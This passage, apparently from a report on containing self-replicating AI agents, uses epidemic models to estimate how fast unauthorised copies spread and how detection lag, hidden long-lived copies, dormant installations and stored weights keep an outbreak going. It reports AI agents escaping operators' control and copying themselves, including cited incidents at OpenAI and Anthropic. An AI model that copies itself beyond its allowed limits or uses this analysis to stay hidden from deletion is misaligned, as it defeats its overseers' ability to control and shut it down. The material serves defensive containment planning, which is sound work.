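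For an AI copy, a symptom is the first sign that lets people recognise it, such as a security alert, an unexplained bill for computing power or a complaint from the machine's owner. People then need time to stop the copy. Fraser and colleagues allow for this delay by counting every infection up to the moment of isolation in θ. Here, θ is the share of its potential copying that a copy completes before someone stops it, so a delay always raises θ.

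Suppose a copy would run for 30 days if nobody interfered, perhaps because its computing budget would then run out. At β = 0.5, R0 is 15, so θ has to be below one fifteenth for R to stay below 1, which is again two days out of 30. If people stop every copy after 1.5 days, θ is 5% and R is 0.75. If they stop only 90% of copies that early and never find the rest, R is 2.2.

Many signs of a copy, unlike a fever, exist only if someone has installed monitoring, so θ depends on the defenders as well as on the agent. Defenders can also search without waiting for a sign, just as mass testing during the COVID-19 pandemic found infected people who had no symptoms.

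Fraser and colleagues recommend estimating θ early in an outbreak by tracing contacts. For AI copies, a transmission tree would also give θ, the share of new copies made before anyone noticed their parent. Thompson and colleagues warn that θ may rise during an outbreak because control is working. If people start deleting copies soon after noticing them, those copies make fewer new ones, so a larger share of new copies comes from parents nobody has noticed. A rise in θ would therefore be good news if R were falling.

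Tracing can also shorten the detection lag. In Fraser and colleagues' model, when isolation is more than 90% effective, tracing and quarantining contacts can reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four. If the records on one host show where a copy started others, investigators can look for those copies before anything else reveals them. The benefit would be small if copies multiplied faster than investigators could follow the records.

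### How large the spread is when someone notices

Nobody deletes copies until someone knows about the spread. If nothing else stops the copies and there are enough hosts, one copy becomes e^(βT) copies on average after T days. At β = 0.5, that is 33 copies after one week, about 1,100 after two weeks and 3.3 million after 30 days.

The lag also depends on the spread, because more copies give people more chances to notice one. Let d be the chance per day that somebody notices a particular copy. With N copies running, new copies start at the rate βN and first notice comes at the rate dN. N cancels out, so the next event is a new copy with probability β/(β + d) and first notice with probability d/(β + d), whatever the size of the spread. The average number of new copies before first notice is therefore β/d. Including the founder, the expected size at first detection is

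1 + β/d.

The average time to first detection is ln(1 + β/d)/β days.

| Chance of notice per copy per day (d) | Average size at first detection | Size in the largest 5% of cases | Average time to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51 | over 150 | 7.9 days |
| 0.001 | 501 | over 1,500 | 12.4 days |
| 0.0001 | 5,001 | over 15,000 | 17.0 days |

At d = 0.001, a single copy that never copied itself would go unnoticed for almost three years on average. People discover the spread in less than two weeks only because there are soon hundreds of copies. Making each copy ten times easier to notice brings discovery forward by only 4.6 days, but it reduces the number of copies at discovery by about 90%.

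People can also use the formula to set a target for inspections. For them to find a spread at an average size of 30 copies, d has to be about 0.017. If they inspect hosts at random and always recognise a copy, they have to check 1.7% of all hosts every day. That may be feasible for a company with 10,000 machines, which would need 170 checks a day, but probably not for the whole internet.

Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, show that the number of cases at first detection has a geometric distribution, so its standard deviation is almost as large as its mean. If infected individuals can recover or leave unnoticed, the number still infectious at first detection is also geometric, whatever the distribution of infectious periods. In the running example, if copies stop by themselves after four days on average and d is 0.001, about half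 of all lines die out before anyone notices them. The others have about 250 copies running on average at first detection.

Investigators can learn little about the rates of copying and detection from the size of a spread at discovery. Trapman and Bootsma point out that this size follows a geometric distribution, which has only one parameter, so even many such sizes can't determine the infection rate, the detection rate and the infectious period separately. If investigators repeatedly found spreads of about 500 copies, they could not tell fast copying with good monitoring from slow copying with poor monitoring. To distinguish the two, they would also need to know when each spread began.

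*The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues, 2020) gives this kind of estimate for the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus. British laboratories first found the variant in a sample taken on 20 September 2020. Health services were detecting about a quarter of infections at the time, and laboratories sequenced about 4.2% of samples, so each infection had roughly a 1% chance of revealing the variant. In the simulations, the variant had been spreading for an average of 46 days by the date of that sample (standard deviation 19.5 days). The average number of people infected was 159 (standard deviation 158), and in one simulation in twenty it was 476 or more.

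With a 1% chance of detection per infection, about 95 people on average catch the variant, up to and including the one whose sample reveals it. The rest of the 159 are infected during the week or so between that person's infection and the sample. Copies of an agent would also multiply between the first sign of them and the time people understood what it meant. At β = 0.5, 500 copies would grow to about 2,200 in three days. They would multiply by about 100,000 over a lag as long as the 23 days between OpenAI's first alert and its containment, if there were enough hosts.

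Czuppon and colleagues also show that outbreaks that survive tend to have grown unusually fast at the start, because slow ones often die out. With β = 0.5 and a mean life of four days, the expected number of copies after two weeks is 33, counting the half of all lines that have died out. The surviving lines average about 65 copies. Investigators see only the survivors, so they are likely to overestimate R if they calculate it from the first few days of growth.

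### Recovering after a late discovery

Late discovery does not change R afterwards in the simple model. Once people delete copies at a rate δ above β, the number falls by δ − β a day. If the spread grew unhindered for T days, the time until the expected number is back to one copy is

βT/(δ − β).

When δ rises to 1 a day, the number of copies falls as fast as it rose, so the 1,100 copies present after 14 days take another 14 days to fall to an expected value of one. At that point there is about a 60% chance that no copies remain. The chance reaches 95% about 19 days after the increase in δ.

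| Mean life after discovery | R | Days from 1,100 copies to an expected one | Total copies to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 days | 0.83 | 70 | 6,600 |
| 1.33 days | 0.67 | 28 | 3,300 |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 14 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 days | 0.25 | 4.7 | 1,500 |

The totals are higher than 1,100 because copies continue to multiply during the clean-up. Deleting each copy in half a day instead of a full day reduces the number of deletions by about a third. Discovering the spread a week earlier reduces it far more, because there would be only 33 copies at the start and about 66 to delete in all. But if deletion after discovery takes more than two days per copy, earlier discovery only postpones the growth.

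### Code Red and the two kinds of response

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly defenders would have had to react to contain it with either address blocking or content filtering. Address blocking ignores all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders have to identify each machine separately. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, so one detection is enough to stop every copy.

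An infected machine probed ten random internet addresses a second. There were 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion (2³²) addresses, so an infected machine found a new victim roughly every 20 minutes, which makes β about 72 a day. Moore and colleagues counted a worm as contained if, with 95% certainty, at most 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. They assumed that every machine on the internet took part in the defence and learned of each detection at the same moment.

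| Worm | Time to find a new victim | Reaction time for address blocking | Reaction time for content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 10 probes a second (at most 1% infected) | 20 minutes | under 20 minutes | under 2 hours |
| 100 probes a second (at most 10% infected) | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 probes a second | 12 seconds | not given | 2 minutes |

The limit for blocking Code Red matches the prediction of R = βL. Each infected machine spreads the worm until defenders block it, so L is the reaction time, which must be shorter than the 20 minutes the worm needs to find a new victim. For a worm that sends 100 probes a second, the formula gives a limit of two minutes, which is a looser match to the simulated three minutes.

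With content filtering, the reaction time is the delay before anyone discovers the spread as a whole. The worm spreads freely until the filter starts, and then it stops everywhere. In two hours, each machine infected at the start would have led to about 400 infections on average, a small share of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. With address blocking and the same two-hour reaction time, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within a day.

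Deleting AI copies host by host is like address blocking. Cancelling every job of one kind, refusing calls to a model that all the copies depend on, or closing an account they share is closer to content filtering. In the running example, people have two days per copy if they must remove each one separately. If one measure could stop every copy at once, they could take 12 days to apply it and would face about 400 copies. Agents at large may have "no single off switch", as Air and colleagues put it, in which case people could only delete them host by host.

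Content filtering also depends on the copies having something in common. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm keeps changing its code, defenders may need a separate filter for each infected machine, which makes filtering no better than blocking. The Toronto worm worked out its own attack for each target, so filters for known attacks could be similarly ineffective against it. A measure against the model its copies ran on might still work.

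A fast reaction can't make up for gaps in the defence. Moore and colleagues assumed that only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic. Those networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm sending 100 probes a second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filtering started.

People responded far too slowly to contain Code Red. Most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw it used, and Moore and colleagues considered 24 hours the least that human administrators could routinely manage. If each infection had lasted 24 hours, R would still have been about 72. The AI agents in the running example copy themselves more than a hundred times more slowly, so the same 24-hour response would bring their R down to 0.5.

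### When lag defeats deletion

Deletion cannot stop the spread if the average copy lasts longer than 1/β even while people are searching, no matter how early they discovered it or how many copies they have already removed. Ordinary investigations could be fast enough if β is 0.06 a day, the estimate for scarce hosts, but at Palisade's figure of 9 a day, removal would in practice have to be automatic.

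If people can stay below that limit after discovery, the time before discovery only increases the number of copies they have to delete. At β = 0.5, that number doubles with every extra 1.4 days. In two weeks, one copy would become two or three at a rate of 0.06 a day, but at 9 a day it would become about 8,000 in a single day. People can still fail if the delay is long enough to produce more copies than they can delete at the necessary speed.

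When spread is slow, detection may be the main difficulty. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* describes simulations in which a virus escapes from a laboratory and health authorities respond with measures such as quarantine and school closures. When R0 was below 1.5, the chance of an epidemic was under 10%, and most of that chance came from escapes that nobody detected. When the authorities detected the escape in time, they contained it in almost every simulation, typically after three infections.

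## When deletion misses some copies

People can delete most copies within a day and still leave R above 1. R depends on the average lifetime of all copies, and a few missed copies can raise that average a great deal. It also matters whether searches miss copies at random or miss the same kind every time.

### Sweeps at intervals

Suppose people search every host at once, once a week, delete the copies they find, and do nothing in between. At a copying rate of β = 0.5 a day, one surviving copy becomes e^3.5, or about 33, by the next sweep. Each sweep therefore has to delete more than 32 of every 33 copies, or about 97%, for numbers to fall from week to week. With a sweep every T days, the share deleted has to exceed 1 − e^(−βT).

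| Days between sweeps | Growth between sweeps | Share each sweep has to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 39% |
| 2 | 2.7-fold | 63% |
| 4 | 7.4-fold | 86% |
| 7 | 33-fold | 97% |
| 14 | 1,100-fold | 99.9% |

A weekly sweep that deletes 95% of copies isn't enough if the survivors copy themselves fast enough. Suppose 100 copies are running before the first sweep. Five survive it, and about 166 are running before the second. By the eleventh sweep there are about 15,000. The team would report a steady 95% success rate and more deletions every week, even though the number of copies was growing.

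Weekly sweeps can work only because they reach every host at once. If people check hosts at staggered times instead, even perfect checks fail when each host's checks are more than four days apart, because copies can move to hosts that people have just checked. In a simultaneous sweep, most copies are young because their number has grown since the last sweep. A sweep that deletes 97% of copies gives them an average life of two days, which is the break-even value in the simplest model.

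Repeating a sweep helps if it misses copies at random. Two sweeps on the same day that each delete 90% of the copies present leave 1%, and a week's growth brings the number back to only a third of what it was before the sweeps. If the same copies escape both times, the second sweep deletes almost none.

Alternating deletion between two networks can work worse than repeatedly clearing the same one. Cadotte gives an extreme example with two abstract classes of agent, which could stand for copies on two networks. In each generation, people clear one network before the copies there can act. Each copy on the other network then starts two new copies on the cleared network and stops. If people clear the same network again, they remove every copy. If they keep switching, they find each network empty when they get to it, and the number of copies doubles every generation. In a milder version, every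 copy leaves some successors on both networks. Always targeting the same network then gives an R of 0.55, whichever network it is, but strict alternation still doubles the population each generation. Targeting each network for at least two generations before switching guarantees a decline in this version.

### Copies that are hard to find

People are slow to find some copies, often just because of where they run, so those copies last longer. We call these copies "hidden", whether or not they do anything to avoid discovery, and we call the rest "conspicuous".

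Suppose that 95% of new copies are conspicuous and last one day on average, while 5% are hidden and last 100 days. The average life is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 days, so

R = 0.5 × 5.95 = 2.98.

Half of all copies are gone within 18 hours and about 95% within five days, yet each copy leaves almost three successors on average. This figure for R comes from multiplying β by the average lifetime of a copy. Dividing β by the average removal rate of new copies, 0.95 a day, instead gives an R of 0.53, which wrongly implies that the number of copies will shrink.

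Deleting conspicuous copies faster can't bring this outbreak under control, because the hidden copies would keep R at 2.5 even if people deleted the conspicuous ones instantly. R falls below 1 only if hidden copies last less than 21 days on average, or if they make up no more than about 1% of new copies.

This outbreak would also look harmless for a long time. Hidden copies produce most of the new copies, but they do so over months, so the total doubles only every 19 days. About 93% of lines started by one randomly chosen copy die out, compared with a third if all copies had the same removal rate and R were 2.98. Once the growth rate is steady, hidden copies make up 54% of all running copies, although they are only 5% of new ones.

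The most doubtful assumption is that hidden copies copy themselves as fast as the others. Copying takes activity, which people can notice. When OpenAI shut down its agents in July 2026, the version it found last had been running with little traffic. If hidden copies started a new copy only once every 20 days, each would leave five successors instead of 50, and R would be 0.73. Hidden copies that last 100 days can keep the spread going only if they copy themselves at least once every nine or ten days. To estimate R, researchers therefore need the copying rate of long-lived copies, because a rate measured on copies that people found quickly may be much too high.

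### A table of which copies start which

The calculation above assumes that every new copy has a 5% chance of being hidden, whichever copy started it. That may be wrong even if all copies are identical. A copy on a poorly monitored network will probably find its next hosts nearby, so hidden copies would tend to start other hidden copies.

Epidemiologists handle such cases with a next-generation matrix. *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2009) explains how to build one. Each column gives the average number of new infections of each type that one infected individual of a particular type causes. Multiplying the matrix by the numbers of each type in one generation gives the expected numbers in the next. After a few generations the mix of types settles down, and each generation then grows or shrinks by the same factor,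 R, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. *Mathematical epidemiology* notes that following all the secondary cases of a single founder no longer gives the reproduction number when subpopulations differ in susceptibility.

Suppose hidden copies last only ten days, so that each starts five others on average. Conspicuous copies still last one day and start half a copy each. If 5% of all new copies were hidden, R would be 0.73 and the spread would die out. Now let 40% of the copies that hidden copies start be hidden too:

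| | Started by one conspicuous copy | Started by one hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| New conspicuous copies | 0.475 | 3 |
| New hidden copies | 0.025 | 2 |

For a matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

R = ½[a + d + √((a + d)² − 4(ad − bc))].

Here a + d is 2.475 and ad − bc is 0.875, which gives R = 2.05. No copy lasts longer or copies itself faster than before. The spread grows only because a larger share of hidden copies' successors are also hidden. In this example, R passes 1 once that share reaches 16%.

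A founding group of 95 conspicuous and five hidden copies leaves about 73 successors, so investigators who estimated R from the first generation would get 0.73 and could miss the growth that follows. Those successors leave 92 copies, and the generation after that has 164. Over the same generations, the hidden share of new copies rises from 5% to 17%, 29% and 33%.

Diekmann and colleagues show that when new infections are split between the types in a fixed ratio, ad − bc is zero and R is a + d. The earlier example with 100-day hidden copies has such a fixed ratio. A conspicuous copy starts 0.475 conspicuous copies and a hidden copy starts 2.5 hidden ones, so R is 2.98, as before.

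Counting only successors of a copy's own type can also make a growing population look as if it is shrinking. Cadotte gives a matrix in which each type leaves 0.75 successors of its own type and 0.5 of the other, so R is 1.25 and the population grows. If the types were copies on two companies' networks, and each company counted only the successors its copies left on its own network, both would conclude that their copies were dying out.

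### How deletion changes the mix

Deletion removes conspicuous copies first, so the share of hidden copies rises even if no copy changes or tries to hide. Suppose all copying has stopped and 1,000 copies are running. Of these, 950 are conspicuous and last a day on average, while 50 are hidden and last 100 days on average. After three days about 96 copies remain, half of them hidden. After a week 47 remain, nearly all of them hidden, and the average removal rate per copy has dropped from 0.95 a day to about 0.03.

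It would take more than a year for the expected number of copies to fall to one, although a projection from the first three days suggests that the last copy would disappear within another week. Deletion slows because the remaining copies were hard to find from the start, not because they learned to evade the search.

This sorting happens even if copies don't inherit their type. If each new copy's type is random, 5% of new copies will be hidden however long people keep deleting. If hidden copies tend to start other hidden copies, the hidden share of new copies also rises, and each generation is harder to find than the last.

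Cadotte compares this with drug resistance. An antibiotic can clear the susceptible germs and leave resistant strains to cause later infections, and chemotherapy can shrink a tumour while drug-tolerant cells survive and cause a relapse. Detection would favour copies that are harder to detect, while limits on computing resources would favour copies that obtain them in other ways. The comparison is fair as arithmetic, but a drug works the same way in every patient, whereas people searching for copies can change their method once they know which ones it misses. Resistance also often puts the germ at a disadvantage, and the equivalent disadvantage for a hidden copy may be slower copying, which could be enough to keep R below 1.

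Cadotte also shows that selection can push a population of agents past a safety limit even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose a developer certifies a population on the condition that, on average, no more than 11% of copying opportunities lead to an unauthorised copy. Nine in ten agents make an unauthorised copy at 1% of their opportunities and one in ten does so at 51%, so the average is 6%. Successors inherit their parent's rate, but the riskier agents leave twice as many successors, so the average rises with each generation.

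| Generation | Share of the riskier type | Average rate of unauthorised copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 18% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 31% | 16.4% |

The odds of picking a riskier agent double with each generation, and the average passes the limit in generation 2. If the faster-copying agents also have proportionally more opportunities to copy themselves, the average per opportunity passes the limit one generation earlier. Over eight generations with ten opportunities in each, the expected number of unauthorised copies is about 22, compared with five if both types left equal numbers of successors.

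These forecasts are for large populations. In a small one, the riskier type may die out by chance. When Cadotte's model starts with one agent of each type and keeps the population at two, the riskier type dies out one time in five, so the forecast is too high.

In this example the riskier type spreads only because it reproduces faster. Deletion can also change the mix of agents if it removes one type sooner than the other. The result of a test on the average agent therefore holds only for the mix at the time of the test.

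### New variants

The types considered so far were all present from the start. *The Role of Evolution in the Emergence of Infectious Diseases* (2003), by Antia, Regoes and colleagues, models what happens when a more infectious type can arise later. In the model, a germ passes from animals to people but infects, on average, fewer than one further person per case. Each chain of infections dies out unless the germ first mutates into a form with an R above 1. *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks*, a guide to a software package that uses this model, reproduces two of its results.

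The same calculation works for AI copies. Suppose 100 copies escape on separate occasions and R is 0.8. Each escaped copy starts a line that averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 members, including itself, so the escapes lead to about 400 further copies. If one new copy in 1,000 is a variant with R = 2, the expected number of variants is 0.4. Each variant's line has a 50% chance of dying out, so the expected number that take hold is 0.2. The probability that at least one takes hold is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

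All 100 outbreaks would probably have ended on their own, and people would have good reason to think deletion was working. The chance depends heavily on how far R is below 1, because lines close to that threshold last longer and produce more copies. With the other figures unchanged, the chance is about 5% at R = 0.5 and about 55% at R = 0.95.

Gandon, Hochberg and colleagues (2012), in *What limits the evolutionary emergence of pathogens?*, give a formula that also covers changes during an infection. For a single founder, the probability that an adapted variant takes hold is approximately

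P = [1/(1 − R)] × (uR + mL) × (1 − 1/R*),

where u is the chance that a new infection is a variant, m is the rate at which an existing infection turns into one, L is the average length of an infection and R* is the variant's reproduction number. With n separate introductions, the chance that at least one variant takes hold is 1 − (1 − P)^n. The formula is accurate when variants are rare.

Because of the term mL, long-lived copies are more dangerous than short-lived ones with the same R. Suppose there are again 100 escapes at R = 0.8, and a running copy also has a one in 1,000 chance per day of turning into the variant. If copies last one day on average, the overall probability is about 35%. If they last ten days and copy themselves a tenth as fast, it is about 90%. Gandon and colleagues note, however, that changes that help a germ within one patient can make it worse at infecting others.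 A copy might similarly adapt to its own host in ways that are useless elsewhere.

Hidden copies could therefore both keep the spread going and give variants time to arise. In the example with 100-day hidden copies, they make up 5% of new copies but 84% of all running time. *Chronic infections can generate SARS-CoV-2-like bursts of viral evolution without epistasis* describes a comparable effect in simulations of a virus. Rare long infections produced variants with several new mutations at once, which then spread through the population. As long as these infections were rare, the number of such bursts of evolution rose roughly in proportion to how common the infections were.

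The 18% figure applies if a single change is enough. Antia and colleagues also considered germs that need several changes and whose intermediate forms spread no better than the original. If the AI copies needed two changes in succession, each with a one in 1,000 chance per new copy, the probability with 100 escapes at R = 0.8 would fall from 18% to less than 0.1%.

### Whether AI copies inherit differences

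Selection across generations requires copies to differ in ways that affect how many successors they leave, and to pass those differences on. A virus makes errors whenever it reproduces, but copied weights are identical to the original. If copies consisted only of weights, there would be no mutation in the biological sense, and u would be practically zero.

A running agent includes more than its weights. Cadotte lists code, instructions and working notes among the things a successor can inherit, and each generation may revise them. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the weights, and later copies inherit the changed weights exactly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, agents inherit modifications from their parents. Some agents become parents more often than others, partly because of weightings the developers chose.

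Wu and colleagues use "mutation" to mean a change in an agent session's behavior while its weights stay fixed. Other sessions can pick up the change, but it is easier to reverse than a change in the weights because a reset may be enough.

There is less evidence that such differences lead to selection. Cadotte acknowledges that present AI systems generally have only some of the necessary features. Small models in Anthropic's trial passed on notes that made later copies more successful at setting up a model, but all the lines may have improved together, so this doesn't show that lines with better notes left more descendants. To demonstrate selection, researchers would need a transmission tree that also records what each copy inherited.

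Notes also differ from genes because an agent can write down what worked. Helpful changes may therefore be much more common than they would be if changes were random errors, although agents that reword instructions can lose useful details. Nobody has measured how often a new copy inherits a change that raises its R above 1, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration. For 100 escapes at R = 0.8, the chance that a variant with R = 2 takes hold would be about 83% if one in 100 new copies inherited such a change, and 2% if one in 10,000 did.

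## Stored copies and other sources that restart the spread

If R is below 1, every line of copies dies out, but new lines can still start. Someone may run a saved copy again, or an agent may escape from the company that operates it. As long as that happens, people have to keep deleting copies, even if they delete each one quickly.

### A steady supply of new copies

Cadotte models this by adding one term to the count. Each copy at large leaves R successors on average and then stops, and F new copies arrive from elsewhere in every generation. Therefore

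next generation = R × present copies + F.

Suppose R is 0.5 and ten copies arrive per generation. Starting from none, the number present is 10, then 15, then 17.5, and it approaches 20. At that point the 20 copies leave ten successors, and the ten arrivals make up the difference. The steady level N satisfies N = RN + F, so

N = F/(1 − R).

An outbreak that starts with 1,000 copies settles at the same low level. It falls to 510 in one generation and to about 28 after seven, and then the decline stalls. Hidden running copies can cause a similar stall, so people can't tell from a flat count which problem they have.

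With constant daily rates, the average number of running copies settles at the number of arrivals per day divided by δ − β. In the running example, where β is 0.5 and copies last 1.5 days, one arrival a day keeps six copies running on average. If only one copy arrives every ten days, the average is 0.6, and about 76% of the time no copies are running. A team could therefore find nothing in most of its searches and wrongly conclude that the problem was over.

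### When the source grows

The source may be a population of agents that a company runs legitimately. Suppose there are 100 authorised agents. Each generation, their number grows by 10% and 1% of them start an unauthorised copy. Each unauthorised copy again produces only half a successor on average.

| Generation | Authorised agents | Unauthorised copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 10 | 259 | 4.3 |
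| 20 | 673 | 11 |
| 30 | 1,745 | 29 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 196 |

After the first few generations, the number of unauthorised copies also grows by 10% a generation. It settles at a fixed share of the authorised population, c/(a − R), where c is the escape rate and a is the factor by which the authorised population grows each generation. In this example the share is 0.01/(1.1 − 0.5), or 1.7%. Faster deletion lowers the share but doesn't change the growth rate. Even if people deleted every unauthorised copy before it left a successor, the share would be 0.9% and the number would still rise by 10% a generation. To keep the number level, the company would have to cut the escape rate by about 9% every generation.

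The 1% escape rate is an illustration and is probably far too high for current systems. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests, covered in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), found three break-ins, or one per 47,000 runs. None of them started a line of copies, so the escape rate in such tests should be lower. But if escapes did happen once per 47,000 runs, a company doing a million such runs a year would add about 21 arrivals annually, and twice as many if it doubled its testing.

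Cadotte also gives the condition under which the problem has an end. Each arrival founds a line of 1/(1 − R) copies on average, so the expected total over all time is

(copies at the start + all later arrivals)/(1 − R).

With R below 1, the total number of copies over time is finite only if the total number of arrivals is finite. If arrivals start at 10 and halve every generation, they add up to 20, and at R = 0.5 they lead to 40 copies in all. If arrivals fall more slowly, from 10 to 5 to 3.3 to 2.5 and so on, the number of copies present still shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit. The difference matters little in practice here, because the slower series adds only about 75 arrivals in a thousand generations.

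For a fixed period, a limit on the expected total number of unauthorised copies is more useful. This limit is the number of opportunities to escape, times the highest chance of escape per opportunity, times the average number of copies each escape adds. With a million opportunities, a chance of one in 100,000 and R = 0.5, each escape adds two copies on average, counting the first, so the expected total is at most 20. Cadotte shows that such a limit holds even if one escape makes later ones more likely, provided the highest chance used in the calculation covers those later opportunities too.

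### How epidemiologists identify a reservoir

Some diseases keep returning to a population that could not sustain them by itself. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon and colleagues, 2002) defines a reservoir relative to a target population, the one people want to protect. The reservoir consists of connected populations or environments where the germ can persist permanently and from which it reaches the target. If people cut off all transmission from outside and the infection then dies out in the target, a reservoir must have been supplying it. Lyme disease, for example, would disappear from humans if ticks stopped carrying the bacteria to them from other species.

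The target for AI copies might be a company's network. If the company disconnected the network and the copies inside died out, new copies had been arriving from outside. If the copies persisted, R inside the network would be at least 1, and the company would have to bring it below 1 before dealing with outside sources. Haydon and colleagues make the same point about foot-and-mouth disease, for which wild buffalo generally become an important source only once vaccination has stopped the virus from persisting in cattle.

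Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, preferred to define a reservoir without reference to a target population, as any ecological system where the germ survives indefinitely. An archive of model weights that nobody can open would arguably qualify. It would not qualify under the definition by Haydon and colleagues, which *Disease reservoirs* reduces to two requirements: the population has to maintain the germ, and there has to be a feasible route to the target. The route matters more when judging deletion, because no copies arrive from an archive without one.

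A place can have many infections without being a reservoir. In Zimbabwe, jackals accounted for more than a quarter of confirmed rabies cases in animals, but it was unclear whether they could sustain the disease or kept catching it from dogs. If they only caught it from dogs, vaccinating dogs would be enough to eliminate human rabies. AI copies on small devices may similarly be numerous without being able to keep the spread going. In the Toronto worm experiment, replicas on machines without a suitable graphics processor depended on a machine that had one.

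Acting on a wrong guess about the source can do serious harm. In the 1950s researchers isolated the parasite that causes Rhodesian sleeping sickness from a single bushbuck, and officials responded by culling wildlife widely. Researchers did not identify cattle as a reservoir until 1966. Haydon and colleagues consider it more powerful to compare genetic data from the target population and the suspected source. With AI copies, matching weights would be weak evidence if thousands of people had downloaded the same file, but matching notes or instructions could show where a new line of copies came from.

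### Where AI copies could restart from

| Source | Can deletion reach it? | What restarts the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | No, once many people have them | A person, or a copy that is still running |
| Private backups | Only if investigators know who has them | A person, or a running copy with access |
| Dormant installations | Yes, if people find the host | The installation itself |
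| Unpatched devices | There is nothing to delete, but owners can patch them | A copy arriving from elsewhere |
| People who restart agents on purpose | No, though the law may deter or stop them | Their own decision |
| Authorised agents | Yes, because the operator controls them | An escape |

Publicly released weights are the hardest of these to remove. *The Closing Window* argues that if a dangerous model can run on an unmonitored group of machines, it may be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. It mentions a RAND report that examined measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet. A shutdown would interrupt copying between networks but leave the files on people's disks.

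Stored agents that depend on a company's model are much easier to disable, because the company can refuse their calls, as with the text-file agents described earlier. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents based on closed models copied only their software and settings, so the copies still depended on the company's model.

A dormant installation is an agent present on a host but not running, perhaps because the machine is switched off, that will start again without human help. Nobody knows how common these would be. A sweep of running programs would miss them, but people could delete them once they examined the right disks.

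Unpatched devices raise R by giving each copy more hosts to take over, and they let a restarted line spread further. They are not a reservoir in the strict sense, because they contain no copy and so cannot restart an outbreak when no copies are left anywhere.

What people can do about a source depends on whether it needs a human to restart the spread. Dormant installations and escaping agents produce arrivals even if nobody wants the spread to continue, so people have to find the installations or secure the operator's systems. Weights on a disk don't start running by themselves, so once no copies are running, the number of restarts from them depends on how many people have the motive and the means to run them. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as a separate threat from agents that copy themselves on their own, and expect that even people with few resources may soon be able to release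 such agents. Emotet's return after its takedown was a deliberate restart.

Dormant installations that the copies themselves leave behind also count toward R, because they are delayed successors. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts 0.75 running copies and leaves 0.5 dormant installations, 60% of which restart before anyone finds them. The dormant installations add 0.3, which raises R from 0.75 to 1.05. Investigators who counted only immediate successors would expect the spread to die out, but it would grow slowly.

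### Smallpox and latent HIV

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The World Health Organization began its intensified programme in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Health workers isolated patients and traced, vaccinated and quarantined their contacts. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* gives several reasons for this success. The virus infected only humans, so no animals could reintroduce it. It caused no latent or persistent infections, people recognised it easily, and a single dose of vaccine gave long-lasting immunity.

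AI copies would fail on most of these points. Stored weights and dormant installations can outlast every running copy, a copy may show no obvious symptom, and a patch closes only some of the ways into a machine. Having more types of host would not by itself rule out eradication, though. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* describes the eradication of rinderpest, a virus that infected cattle, buffalo and many other domestic species.

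Smallpox also shows that stored material doesn't have to undo an eradication. Laboratories kept stocks of the virus past the 1999 date set for destroying them and still had them twenty years later, yet eradication has held. Few institutions hold the known stocks, and none of them wants to start an outbreak. Model weights that only a few companies hold under guard might be comparable to these stocks, unlike weights on a public download site.

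HIV behaves more like a spread with dormant installations. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, but it survives in resting cells. Some of these cells probably reactivate during treatment too, but the drugs prevent new growth. In *HIV Reactivation from Latency after Treatment Interruption*, Pinkevych, Cromer and colleagues (2015) studied 100 patients who stopped treatment. Virus levels usually stayed undetectable for about a week, while the drugs left the body and the virus grew to a measurable level. After that, the share of patients without detectable virus fell exponentially, as it would if restarts happened at random. The researchers estimated one successful restart every six days on average.

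Suppose people stop searching for AI copies, which raises R from 0.75 to 2, and a dormant installation restarts every ten days. Each restart then has a 50% chance of starting a line of copies that lasts, so a growing outbreak begins after 20 days on average. To delay it to an average of one year, people would have to reduce the rate of restarts about 18-fold before they stopped searching.

For HIV, Pinkevych and colleagues estimated that a year's delay would take a 50- to 70-fold reduction in the reservoir. Eliminating the virus would require removing all one million to 60 million resting cells. Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2016) disputed the estimate in *Insufficient Evidence for Rare Activation of Latent HIV*. They had previously calculated about four restarts a day, a rate at which the same delay would take a reduction of nearly 1,500-fold. Researchers who could follow patients closely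 therefore disagreed by a factor of 24 about how often a reservoir restarts an infection, and anyone estimating F for AI copies would have far less evidence.

These calculations treat the restart rate as proportional to the size of the reservoir, which *Models of SIV rebound after treatment interruption that involve multiple reactivation events* calls a common assumption. It seems reasonable for dormant installations that restart independently, since removing half of them would halve the number of restarts. It is a poor assumption for downloaded weights, because even if people deleted 98% of the files, anyone who wanted to restart the agent could still get a remaining copy, and F might hardly change.

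### Conficker after the response

Conficker, a Windows worm first detected in November 2008, shows that infections can last long after an apparently successful response. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Microsoft, internet registries and security researchers then formed a working group, which took over or blocked the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This largely cut the machines off from the worm's creators, who later abandoned them.

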